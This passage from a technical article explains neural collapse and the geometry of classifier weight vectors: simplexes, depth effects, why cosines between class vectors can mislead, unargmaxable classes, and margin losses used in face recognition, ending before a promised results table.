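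Swin-T on ImageNet falls in this regime, with 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions. A simplex of 1,000 classes would have a distance of 1.001, so the lack of dimensions costs almost no separation. But the ideal arrangement is no longer unique. With six classes in four dimensions, two of the options are:

- a tetrahedron of four classes, with the other two as an opposite pair perpendicular to it;
- two triangles of three classes each, in perpendicular planes.

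Which arrangement has the lower loss depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the first does, because the number of rivals at 90°, the closest angle that occurs, matters most. Summed over the six classes, there are 16 such rivals in the first arrangement and 18 in the second. At a temperature of 1, rivals at wider angles matter more, and the triangles have a slightly lower loss.

For Swin-T, the first kind of arrangement would be 231 opposite pairs and one simplex of 538 classes, while the second would be 232 small simplexes of four or five classes. Classes are interchangeable in the theory, so it doesn't determine which ones share a group. Real networks only approximate these arrangements. Softmax codes are mostly unknown for more than 2d classes, and most language models have far more than that.

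### Depth can favour fewer dimensions

Garrod and colleagues add L − 1 matrices between the free features and the final layer, with no weight decay or nonlinearity. The logits are then a product of L + 1 matrices, counting the feature matrix. For L = 2 with at least six classes, or L ≥ 3 with at least four, the simplex is no longer the maximum-margin solution, but it remains a local optimum that training can reach.

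A matrix that carries many dimensions has to divide its total squared length among them. If L + 1 matrices each have length 1 and spread it equally over r dimensions, their product has length r^(−L/2). A simplex uses K − 1 dimensions, so depth shrinks its logits more than those of an arrangement that uses fewer dimensions.

Ji and colleagues' square shows how this changes the outcome. With logits of equal length, the square's smallest lead is only 0.61 times that of the simplex. But the square uses two dimensions instead of three, so each increase of L by 1 multiplies its relative lead by √1.5. If all the matrices have equal length, its smallest lead relative to that of the simplex is:

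| L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the square / lead of the simplex | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

From L = 3 onward, the square is better, which matches the theorem for four classes. Garrod and colleagues also prove that, among arrangements that meet certain symmetry conditions, the best one as depth grows without limit is a regular polygon in a plane. A deep network can therefore produce the same figure as a network whose final layer has only two units.

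Early training adds to the effect. When the logits are small and L is greater than 1, stronger dimensions grow relatively faster, so small initial differences become large. Width counteracts this. In a very wide, randomly initialised network, the first changes to the logits have almost exactly the simplex pattern, so all dimensions start with nearly equal strength.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that added a head of extra ReLU layers to ResNet-20, the logits used fewer dimensions when the head was deeper and generally more when it was wider. With the shallowest head, they used about K − 1 dimensions, as in a simplex.

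*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for the architectures in its title. The two results need not conflict, because those networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A dimension can then pass through a layer without using any of that layer's weights, which removes much of the penalty described above. Garrod and colleagues also suspect that skip connections matter, noting that most of the networks in Papyan and colleagues' study had them, while VGG, which does not, showed the weakest collapse.

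### A circle for modular addition

The free-feature model treats classes as unrelated labels, but in some tasks the classes are related. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 97, where the input is two numbers from 0 to 96 and the class is the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. The 97 class weight vectors ended up on a circle in two dimensions, rather than forming a simplex, which would need 96. The vectors that represent the input numbers also ended up on a circle.

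A circle suits this task because the network can add two numbers by adding their vectors. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them. If number i sits at an angle of i × 720°/97, the halfway direction for i and j is at (i + j) × 360°/97 or directly opposite. The angle therefore encodes the remainder of i + j divided by 97, once the network has determined which of the two directions applies.

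Tan and colleagues explain the order of events using the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector h, which is always a combination of the class weight vectors. Once the weight vectors lie in a plane, the gradient can move the features only within that plane, and weight decay removes any component outside it.

They also calculate that a circle has a lower total loss than a simplex when the penalty on the weights is large enough. The penalty is a coefficient times the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. With all vectors at length 1 and a temperature of 1, the circle's cross-entropy is 0.236 higher than the simplex's, but its nuclear norm is only 13.9, compared with 96.5 for the simplex. The circle therefore has the lower total loss if the coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.0029.

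That figure depends heavily on the assumed scale. At a temperature of 1, even the simplex gives the correct class a probability of only 3%. At a temperature of 0.1, where the simplex reaches 99.6%, the circle's disadvantage is 2.5 and the threshold is about 0.03.

The nuclear norm is the right penalty only if W is a product of two matrices under weight decay. The ordinary sum of squared weights is 97 for both arrangements. So the calculation shows the same bias toward few dimensions that depth creates, and it would apply equally to 97 unrelated classes. Addition is different because the earlier layers can compute positions on a circle by a simple rule that also works for pairs of numbers absent from the training data.

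### Whether collapse explains accuracy on new inputs

In Papyan and colleagues' study, test accuracy usually rose while the measures of collapse fell. Both changes came with longer training, so other changes during training may explain the higher accuracy. The study therefore doesn't establish that collapse helps networks generalise (classify new inputs correctly).

The theory gives little support for the idea that a simplex implies good performance on new data. A free-feature model contains no inputs, so its optimal arrangement is the same even when the labels are random, and real networks trained on random labels also collapse. E and Wojtowytsch worried early on that the simplex might merely be the optimum of a very flexible model, and so guarantee nothing about new data.

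*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) presents experimental evidence against the link between collapse and generalisation. It found that features do not collapse on test sets and, as Hong and Ling summarise it, that collapse is undesirable in some kinds of transfer learning, where a network's features are used for another task. The lack of test collapse is unsurprising, because if the test features of each class shrank to that class's training mean, the nearest-mean rule would make no mistakes on the test set.

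The point about transfer is stronger, because if a network maps every dog to the same feature vector, no new final layer can tell the breeds apart. But Hong and Ling cite studies in which collapsed networks transferred well to new classes with only a few examples each. Low variation within classes makes it easier to estimate a new class's mean from a few examples, provided the features still separate that class from others, but it is harmful when the new task depends on differences that the old labels ignored.

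Garrod and colleagues provide a better comparison than early versus late training, because all their networks, including those with flatter arrangements, were trained to the end. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those whose logits used fewer dimensions tended to have lower test accuracy. This is some evidence that spreading the classes widely helps, at least on that dataset. But the relationship was loose, and the networks also differed in depth and width, either of which could affect accuracy directly. In modular addition, by contrast, the networks that generalise use only two dimensions.

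## Judging which classes the network treats as similar

If a network's class weight vectors formed an exact regular simplex, every pair would have the same cosine, and the vector for beagles would be as far from the one for bloodhounds as from the one for buses. Closeness between two weight vectors can therefore be evidence that the network treats the classes as similar only when the weights depart from a simplex. Such departures can reflect real similarity, but the cosine between two weight vectors is often a poor measure of it.

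### Why related classes may have similar vectors

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu found somewhat higher cosines between related classes, such as dog breeds, than between unrelated ones. Cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect this, because it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. Suppose that, among photographs with nearly the same feature vector, most show a beagle, 10% show a bloodhound and 0.01% show a bus. The loss is then lowest when the bloodhound's logit is log(1,000), or about 6.9, higher than the bus's. The bloodhound's weight vector must therefore have a larger dot product with that feature vector than the bus's does.

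A single high cosine still needs to be compared with what chance would produce. In ResNet50, a centred cosine of 0.08 between the two most similar ImageNet classes would not be evidence that the network treats them as similar, because the most similar pair among 1,000 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.10.

Features can also retain similarities that the labels ignore. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters that formed a simplex. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes and were still there after 1,000 epochs. Using only the features and the five labels, the researchers split each cluster in two and trained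 a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It identified the original classes of test images with over 93% accuracy, about what a ResNet18 achieves when trained on all ten labels.

This is good evidence that nearly collapsed features contain information about the inputs, but not about the class weight vectors, because that network has only five and none belongs to airplanes alone. In later work, Tan, Gai and Zhang found a relation between classes in the weights themselves, where the 97 possible remainders in modular addition lay on a circle.

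Yang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, splitting each class at random into two labels. Partway through training, the features formed ten clusters, one for each original class, but after the network had fitted every training label, they formed twenty. Two random halves of the cat photographs differ only in their labels, yet long training separated their features. A low similarity between two classes in a heavily trained network therefore doesn't show that their images look different.

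### Similar vectors that never compete

A high cosine between two class weight vectors, even after centring, doesn't guarantee that some input can leave the network undecided between just those two classes, as one might expect if they were similar. Nielsen shows this with five centred class weight vectors in two dimensions. Two classes with a cosine of −0.6 can tie for first place, but two with a cosine of 0.8 can do so only at h = 0, where all five classes tie.

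The vectors in the next table have the same two cosines and behave in the same way. They sum to zero, and the layer has no biases.

| Class | Weight vector | Logit at h = (0, 1) | Logit at h = (0, −1) | Logit at h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 9) | 9 | −9 | 21 |
| 2 | (−3, 9) | 9 | −9 | 15 |
| 3 | (0, 10) | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| 4 | (−28, −14) | −14 | 14 | −56 |
| 5 | (28, −14) | −14 | 14 | 0 |

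Classes 1 and 2 are 37° apart, with a cosine of 0.8. Their logits are equal only when the first entry of h is zero. At those points, class 3 beats both if the second entry is positive, and classes 4 and 5 beat both if it is negative. Class 1 wins at some other points, such as (1, 2), but class 2 is never the runner-up when class 1 wins, because class 3 always scores higher than class 2 there.

Classes 4 and 5 are 127° apart, with a cosine of −0.6, but no other class lies between them. At (0, −1) they tie for first, each with a probability of almost exactly one half. Someone who ranked the pairs by cosine would call classes 1 and 2 similar and classes 4 and 5 nearly opposite, even though classes 4 and 5 compete more closely than classes 1 and 2 do.

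Making all the vectors equally long doesn't fully solve the problem, as Nielsen also points out. Suppose three vectors of equal length lie at 0°, 20° and 37° in a plane, with other classes on the far side of the circle. The outer two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, but the middle class outscores both outer classes wherever they would otherwise tie for first.

If the weight vectors have equal lengths and there are no biases, each class can tie for first with the class whose weight vector is nearest to its own. Let the vectors have length 1, let j be the nearest neighbour of i, and let their cosine be c. At h = w_i + w_j, both classes score 1 + c. Any other class k scores w_k·w_i + w_k·w_j. The first term is at most c, because j is the nearest neighbour of i, and the second is below 1, so k scores less. Cosines can therefore be used to find one possible rival for each class in a normalised classifier,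 though Nielsen's conclusion that they should not be used to explain probabilities is right in general.

A two-dimensional picture also makes ties look rarer than they are in wide networks. If K is at most d + 1 and the decision vectors span K − 1 dimensions, we can produce any centred logits by choosing a suitable feature vector. In a ResNet50 that meets this condition, any of the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes can tie for first, even classes as different as beagles and buses. However, the required feature vector may have negative entries, which a ReLU rules out.

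Even far fewer dimensions can be enough. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) relates a language model's ability to make several tokens likely at once to a property of convex polytopes called neighbourliness. For random weight vectors, any k of the K tokens can be likely together once the number of dimensions reaches some constant times k log(K/k). For pairs among 1,000 classes, k log(K/k) is only about 12. So Nielsen's example shows that we can't generally infer from a cosine whether two classes compete, but in a wide network almost any two classes could, and it is more useful to ask which ones do on real inputs.

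### What a complete table of cosines determines

Cosines are more informative for sigmoid classifiers, which can assign several labels to one input, such as "beach" and "dog" to the same photograph. A sigmoid classifier turns each logit z_c into a separate probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z_c)), and assigns label c if the logit is above zero.

Nielsen and Grivas (2026) prove that the cosines between all pairs of weight vectors determine which combinations of labels such a classifier can produce. Their proof appears in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Without biases, the result holds because the cosines fix the directions of all the vectors, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement, and the sign of w_c·h doesn't depend on the length of w_c.

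In a sigmoid classifier, the angle between two labels' weight vectors has a direct meaning. If all directions of h are equally common, two labels at an angle θ get different answers for a fraction θ/180° of inputs, which is about 20% at 37°. Adding the same vector to every weight vector would change the classifier's predictions, so raw cosines aren't arbitrary as they are under softmax, where that shift leaves the predictions unchanged.

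A table of cosines determines which label combinations are possible, but many different tables fit the same combinations. Replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹ changes the cosines without changing which combinations are possible.

Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, show that a classifier with three labels, two features and no biases can produce only six of the eight label combinations. In a classifier that assigned 8,921 medical codes from 50 features, they found a combination of seven codes from the test data that no feature vector could produce. They also show how to choose the weights so that 2k + 1 features are enough to produce every combination of up to k labels.

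For softmax, the comparable question is which rankings of the classes are possible, from most to least probable. A ranking depends on the signs of (w_i − w_j)·h, so the same argument applies to decision vectors. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all the decision vectors determine the possible rankings, whereas the cosines between the class weight vectors do not. Their poster shows two classifiers with the same cosines between weight vectors, only one of which can rank class 3 first. A pair of centred classifiers with this property is:

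| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| w_1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| w_2 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| w_3 | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| w_4 | (−7, −7) | (−5, −5) |
| Logits at h = (1, 1) | 4, 4, 6, −14 | 4, 4, 2, −10 |
| Can class 3 win? | Yes | No |

Corresponding weight vectors point in the same direction in both classifiers, so all six cosines are the same. But the lengths of w_3 and w_4 differ between the classifiers, which changes the directions of the decision vectors. For example, the angle between w_1 − w_3 and w_1 − w_4 is 104° in the first classifier and 47° in the second.

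Both classifiers allow 12 of the 24 possible rankings. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains that this number depends only on K, d and whether there are biases, unless the weights happen to line up in a special way. Training determines which rankings are available, and in the second classifier none of the 12 has class 3 first.

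### Classes that can never win

The second classifier's w_3 is a weighted average of the other three vectors:

(1, 1) = 3/7 × (4, 0) + 3/7 × (0, 4) + 1/7 × (−5, −5).

The logit of class 3 is therefore the same weighted average of the other three logits for every h. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers being averaged, so the logit of class 3 can never be higher than all the others. The set of all weighted averages of the vectors is their convex hull. In the plane, this is the shape a rubber band would form around their tips. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove that a word whose vector lies inside the hull always has a lower probability than at least one other word. They call this the stolen probability effect.

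Unlike a cosine, this test gives the same result after a common shift of the weight vectors or any invertible change of axes, because both preserve weighted averages. It also shows why a class can be close to another in angle but unable to compete with it for the highest logit. This cannot happen when the weight vectors have equal length, because class c then has the highest logit at h = w_c.

Biases complicate the test. Demeter and colleagues correctly argue that a bias changes the limit on a word's probability only by a constant factor, but a large enough factor lets the word win. If class 3 in the second classifier gets a bias of 1 and the others get none, class 3 wins at h = 0 and in a closed triangle around that point. Park, Kim and Lee found a round region near the origin in a two-unit CIFAR-10 network where one class had an unusually large bias, and this appears to be an example of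 the same effect.

Grivas and colleagues allow for biases by searching for a feature vector h that satisfies

(w_t − w_i)·h + (b_t − b_i) > 0 for every other class i.

The exact method is a linear programme, an optimisation with linear constraints. It finds the h that gives class t the largest possible margin over the highest-scoring other class, with every entry of h between −100 and 100. If no h satisfies the constraints, class t can't get the highest score within those limits.

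Solving this for every token in a large vocabulary is slow, so a quicker search comes first. It starts at h = w_t. If another class i has the highest score there, the search reflects h across the boundary between i and t, which puts t ahead of i, and then checks again. Only tokens that still don't have the highest score after 2,500 steps need the exact method.

Demeter and colleagues had reported thousands of interior words in small language models. In one type of model, the count fell from 6,155 with 50 dimensions to 2,064 with 200. These counts are uncertain because the researchers used an approximate detector and set its threshold to the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words. As predicted, the flagged words had low maximum probabilities. In the 50-dimensional model, the 500 flagged words with the highest maximum probabilities had an average maximum of 0.004%, compared with 44%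 for the top 500 of the other words.

Grivas and colleagues then tested 150 publicly available models with 256 to 1,024 dimensions. None of the seven language models had a token that could never score highest, and only 13 of the 143 translation models did. Nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or single characters. Only two were word stems, including "erecti", which came mostly from misspellings and rare medical terms. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no such token.

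A narrow layer doesn't have to exclude any class. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that having few dimensions limits the probabilities a model can express, but not which token can be the most probable. Even in two dimensions, any number of classes can each have the highest score for some input to the layer if their weight vectors lie on a circle. With random weights for 10,000 classes, Grivas and colleagues expect no excluded class above about 30 dimensions. The test is therefore worth running on a narrow layer with many rare classes, but will usually find no excluded class in a wide one.

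### How neighbours change between training runs

A correct description of how one network arranges the classes may still describe an accident of its training. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Each network had two-dimensional features, so the classes lay in a circle and each class had two neighbours.

| Pair of classes | Runs in which they were neighbours |
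|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 10 of 10 |
| Automobile and truck | 10 of 10 |
| Airplane and bird | 5 of 10 |

If the order around the circle were random, a given pair would be neighbours in 2/9 of runs, or about two in ten. Cats and dogs were neighbours in all ten runs, which is far beyond chance, so cats are close to dogs for networks trained on these images. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs, and frogs lay between them in four of the other five. A pair chosen in advance would be neighbours in at least five runs about 5% of the time by chance, but there are 45 pairs, so some would probably reach five by chance. Someone who had trained only one network could have reported airplanes and birds as similar with the same confidence as cats and dogs.

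Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating classes with very similar images would hurt performance, while other classes can go in several equally good places. Using only two dimensions exaggerates this freedom of placement, because a class then has only two neighbours and must leave out other plausible ones. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar features across runs.

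Large models also vary with the random seed. Grivas and colleagues tested three translation models that differed only in their seeds, and 8 tokens needed the exact method in one, 3 in another and 366 in the third. None of those tokens was excluded, so this difference in the weights did not affect which tokens could get the highest score.

How closely must two networks agree before we can expect them to relate their classes in the same way? In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues answered in terms of centred logits. Let D be the average squared distance between the two networks' centred logit vectors, and let μ be the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. Then

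mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D/(dμ).

The mean canonical correlation is 1 if one network's features are an invertible linear map of the other's. With d = 50, μ = 0.5 and D = 5, its lower bound is 0.8. But if the logits hardly vary in one direction, μ is tiny and the bound gives no information.

They tested this by training "student" networks to copy a "teacher". Some students matched the teacher's probabilities by minimising the KL divergence, and others matched its logits by minimising the absolute differences.

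| Task | What the student matched | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven synthetic classes, 2 features | Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Seven synthetic classes, 2 features | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 features | Probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 features | Logits | 49.2% | 0.77 |

In one example from the synthetic task, class 1 lay next to classes 2 and 6 in the teacher. Only the student that matched logits kept these neighbours, although the one that matched probabilities also classified almost perfectly. On this task, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of the difference may come from how well each student trained.

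Two networks can produce identical logits but have different cosines between their weight vectors. Their possible rankings, confusions and correlations between logits are still the same, so these are safer to compare across networks than cosines.

### Measuring similarity on real inputs

Calling two classes similar can mean that they compete for the same inputs or that their scores tend to rise and fall together. Two classes can be similar in one sense but not the other, so it helps to decide which sense a claim uses before measuring similarity.

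To judge which classes compete, Nielsen recommends looking at shared decision boundaries. Grivas and colleagues' linear programme can test whether classes i and j share one if we require their logits to be equal and higher than all the others. Nearly every pair passes this test in a wide network, so it is more informative to count how often j has the second-highest logit among held-out inputs that the network assigns to class i. We could instead count how often j has the smallest margin, which means its boundary with i is the nearest to the input, but which class is nearest depends on the inner product.

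The confusion rate, the share of class i's held-out inputs that the network assigns to j, measures competition even more directly. Unlike a cosine, it can differ between the two directions. For example, a network may often mistake wolves for huskies but rarely the reverse. The estimate is imprecise when there are few images per class. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, finding no confusion is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Averaging the probability of class j over all images of class i uses more information, but the result also depends on how well calibrated the network is.

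To find out whether two scores rise and fall together, we can compute the correlation between their centred logits over held-out inputs:

w_iᵀΣw_j / √(w_iᵀΣw_i × w_jᵀΣw_j),

where the class weight vectors are centred and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. In the five-class example, classes 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.8. But if the first feature has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, the two terms in the numerator are −81 and 81, and the correlation is zero. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the inputs differ.

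The logits of two classes can be highly correlated even when the network doesn't confuse the classes. Suppose the logits of two dog breeds are g + b and g − b, where g measures how doglike an image is and b distinguishes the breeds. If g and b are uncorrelated across the dataset, with variances of 9 and 1, the logits have a correlation of 0.8. The first breed's logit exceeds the second's by 2b, which can still have the right sign for every image of either breed. The correlation comes from the images that show no dog, for which both logits are low. Recomputing the correlation on images of the two breeds alone shows what separates them.

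These measures need held-out inputs. On the training data of a fully collapsed network with balanced classes, there are no confusions and every pair of logits has the same correlation, −1/(K − 1), so the measures are as uninformative about class similarity as the weights of a perfect simplex.

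## Training a classifier so that its angles carry meaning

In an ordinary classifier, lengths and biases affect the decision along with angles, so an angle read alone can mislead. A cosine classifier removes the other two influences during training. It has no biases, divides every feature vector and class weight vector by its length, and multiplies the result by a fixed scale s:

z_c = s cos θ_c.

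Doing this to an already trained network can change its decisions. The toy classifier, for example, would then predict class 2 at h = (1, 1). The earlier layers therefore have to learn under the same rule.

Most of these methods come from face recognition, where a system usually has to compare people who were not in its training data. Engineers discard the final layer after training and compare two photographs by the cosine between their feature vectors. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) argues that training should use the cosine too. Otherwise the network can lower the loss on an easy photograph by lengthening h without turning it, which doesn't help the later comparison. In the paper's test on YouTube videos, normalising the features raised accuracy from 93.1% to 96.1%.

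### Why the scale is needed

A cosine can't exceed 1, so without a scale the logits stay too close together. With ten classes and s = 1, a perfect simplex gives the right class a logit of 1 and every other class −1/9. The right class's probability is then

1 / (1 + 9 exp(−10/9)) ≈ 25%.

With 1,000 classes it is 0.3%. To reach a probability P at the centre of each class, Wang and colleagues show that the scale must be at least

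(K − 1)/K × log((K − 1)P/(1 − P)).

For P = 99%, this is 6.1 with ten classes, 11.5 with 1,000 and 13.8 with 10,000.

Face recognition commonly uses s = 64, which creates the opposite problem. Suppose there are 10,000 classes and h is at right angles to every wrong class's weight vector. The right class then reaches 99% probability while h is still 78° from its weight vector. The loss is already small, so training does little to move h closer to that vector.

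### Three margins

A margin corrects this by lowering the correct class's logit during training, so h has to move closer to its class weight vector before the loss becomes small. The other logits stay at s cos θ_j, the loss is the usual cross-entropy, and the margin is removed at test time.

The best-known versions are *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017), CosFace, and *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018). In the table, θ is the angle between h and the correct class's weight vector, and the last column repeats the calculation with 10,000 classes.

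| Loss | Correct class's logit | m | Logit at 60°, s = 64 | Angle at which the probability reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | s cos θ | – | 32 | 78° |
| SphereFace | s cos(mθ) | 1.35 | 10.0 | 57° |
| CosFace | s(cos θ − m) | 0.35 | 9.6 | 56° |
| ArcFace | s cos(θ + m) | 0.5 radians | 1.5 | 49° |

The SphereFace row follows a later version by Deng and colleagues. The original normalises only the class weight vectors, so |h| takes the place of s, and it requires m to be a whole number. Because cos(mθ) starts to rise again once mθ passes 180°, the original replaces it with a function that keeps falling:

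ψ(θ) = (−1)^k cos(mθ) − 2k, for θ between kπ/m and (k + 1)π/m.

This function is so steep that training was unstable, so Liu and colleagues had to mix in the ordinary softmax loss. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) later proposed a more stable variant in *SphereFace Revived*.

Each margin opens a gap between neighbouring classes. If two classes have weight vectors an angle φ apart, and h moves from one to the other along the circle through both, it crosses a gap in the middle where it meets neither class's condition. There, neither class's logit, once lowered by the margin, exceeds the other's ordinary logit. The gap is φ(m − 1)/(m + 1) wide for SphereFace, 2 arcsin(m/(2 sin(φ/2))) for CosFace and m for ArcFace.

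| Angle between the weight vectors | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 13° | 29° | 29° |
| 60° | 9° | 41° | 29° |
| 40° | 6° | 62° | 29° |

Wang and colleagues object that SphereFace's gap shrinks for similar classes, which are the hardest to separate. CosFace's gap widens for similar classes, which causes the opposite problem. If the two weight vectors are less than about 49° apart, even a feature vector h that points exactly along its own class's weight vector fails the condition. To meet the condition, h has to turn past that weight vector, away from the other class. This probably matters little in practice, because in the networks that Deng and colleagues measured, a class's nearest neighbour was about 70° away on average. Raising CosFace's margin improved accuracy only up to about 0.35, and training failed to converge above 0.45.

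### What the margins achieved on faces

Deng and colleagues compared the losses by training a ResNet50 on half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, then testing it on whether two photographs showed the same person.

| Loss | Everyday photographs (LFW) | Front and profile views (CFP-FP) | Different ages (AgeDB-30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.08% | 94.39% | 92.33% |
| Normalised, no margin | 98.56% | 89.79% | 88.72% |
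| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | 99.11% | 94.38% | 91.70% |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 99.51% | 95.44% | 94.56% |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 99.53% | 95.56% | 95.15% |

Normalising without a margin gave the worst results on all three tests, which fits the calculation above, where a large scale made the loss small too early. Without a margin, the average angle between a class's weight vector and its mean feature vector was 44°, compared with 14° for ArcFace, so normalisation alone does not make w_c represent its class well.

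These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the differences between the losses were small compared with other factors. On MegaFace, where the task is to find the right person among a million other photographs, a larger ArcFace network identified 81.0% of faces and a CosFace network 80.6%. After Deng and colleagues corrected the test's many wrong labels, the figures rose to 98.4% and 97.9%.

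More training data also shrinks the advantage. In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network on 5.8 million photographs, and ArcFace's lead over ordinary softmax on AgeDB-30 was only 0.3 points, compared with 2.8 in the table. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArcFace and CosFace are still the most commonly used margin losses, but that newer losses that adapt the margin to each photograph outperform them.

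### Giving feature length a job

A cosine classifier normalises h, so a short h can't make its prediction less confident. If a blurred photograph has a cosine of 0.3 with one class and 0.2 with the next, a scale of 64 gives odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of the first, however short h was. Several successors to ArcFace therefore use the length that normalisation discards.

MagFace makes the length of the feature vector h a measure of image quality. It replaces ArcFace's fixed margin with one that grows with |h|, and adds a loss term that shrinks as |h| grows. Lengthening a vector then lowers the total loss only if the vector points close to its class weight vector. Meng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the margin and the added term, the length that minimises the loss increases as h gets closer to its own class and further from the others. When a system has several photographs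 of one person, it can average the unnormalised feature vectors so that clear photographs count for more.

Kim, Jain and Liu (2022), in *AdaFace*, leave the length free and use it to decide which training examples deserve attention. Their correct-class logit is

s[cos(θ − mq) − m − mq],

where q compares |h| with its recent average and ranges from −1 for short vectors to 1 for long ones. At q = −1 this is ArcFace's formula, and at q = 0 it is CosFace's.

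The purpose is clearer from the gradient. An angular margin multiplies the pull towards the correct class by a factor that depends on θ. With m = 0.4, the factors are:

| Angle to the correct class | Short feature vector (q = −1) | Long feature vector (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30° (easy) | 1.60 | 0.25 |
| 120° (hard) | 0.70 | 1.15 |

Among photographs with long feature vectors, training gives more weight to those that are hard to classify, because they probably contain details that the network has yet to use. Among photographs with short vectors, it gives less weight to the hard ones, because the faces may be unrecognisable and fitting them could teach the network to rely on clothing or image resolution.

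All this assumes that length reflects quality. In a network trained with a margin loss, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between length and an automatic quality score, so length accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that score. The score is also a doubtful guide to how useful a photograph is for recognition. When Babnik and colleagues discarded the photographs with the lowest scores, the error rate went up. They also found that photographs with long feature vectors varied widely in usefulness, and that among the most useful photographs, longer vectors went with lower usefulness. FunFace therefore combines length with a ratio between h's cosine with its own class and its cosine with the nearest other class. It was competitive with other methods on high-quality photographs and better on low-quality ones.

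### Fixing the final layer as a simplex

If training tends towards a regular simplex anyway, the designer can fix the class weight vectors as a simplex at the start and train only the earlier layers. The drawback is that the choice of orientation is arbitrary, and the features then have to turn to match it.

Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, instead steer the final layer towards the simplex nearest to the current features. At each training step, their method updates a running average of the class means, centres it and scales it to a total length of 1. It then searches for the matrix U, with perpendicular columns of length 1, that minimises

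|H − UM|² + (δ/2)|U − U_previous|²,

where the columns of H are the class means and those of M form a standard simplex. The first term keeps the simplex close to the features, and the second stops it from jumping between equally good orientations. The class weight vectors are then the columns of UM, up to a common scale.

The table shows median test accuracies over five runs. All three versions normalise their features and weights.

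| Dataset and network | Epoch | Trained layer | Fixed simplex | Guided simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 52.6% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 200 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 50 | 45.9% | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 200 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 50 | 86.7% | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 200 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |

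The main benefit is faster training. The guided simplex beat the trained layer in all seven combinations of dataset and network at epoch 50, but in only three at epoch 200. The large ImageNet gain may also be temporary, since Markou and colleagues cite a report that an ordinary layer with the same optimiser reaches 65.5% by epoch 350. The fixed simplex was unreliable on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, where its final accuracy ranged from 57% to 91% across runs.

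The full method also sends gradients through the search for U, which can take a lot of memory. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, training used 2.6 GB with an ordinary layer, 2.7 GB with the guided simplex alone, and 18.9 GB with the extra gradients. The extra gradients were impractical on ImageNet, so the results above omit them, and memory rose only from 27.5 to 27.8 GB. On small datasets, omitting them made little difference to performance.

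### Comparing each class with a batch of examples

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, keep the class weight vectors trainable and change what the loss compares. An ordinary softmax loss compares one example with K classes. Their loss NTCE instead compares the weight vector of the example's class with every example in the batch:

−log(exp(s cos(w_c, h_i)) / Σ exp(s cos(w_c, h_j))), summing over all examples j in the batch.

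This sum includes other examples of class c, so the loss partly pushes them away from their own weight vector. A second loss, NONL, leaves those examples out of the sum. Koromilas and colleagues prove that, if the features can be chosen freely and the classes are balanced, both losses reach their minimum only when the weight vectors form a regular simplex and coincide with the class means.

They tested both losses against ordinary cross-entropy, plain normalised softmax (NormFace) and a fixed simplex with its own loss. The last two columns are for unbalanced versions of CIFAR, in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

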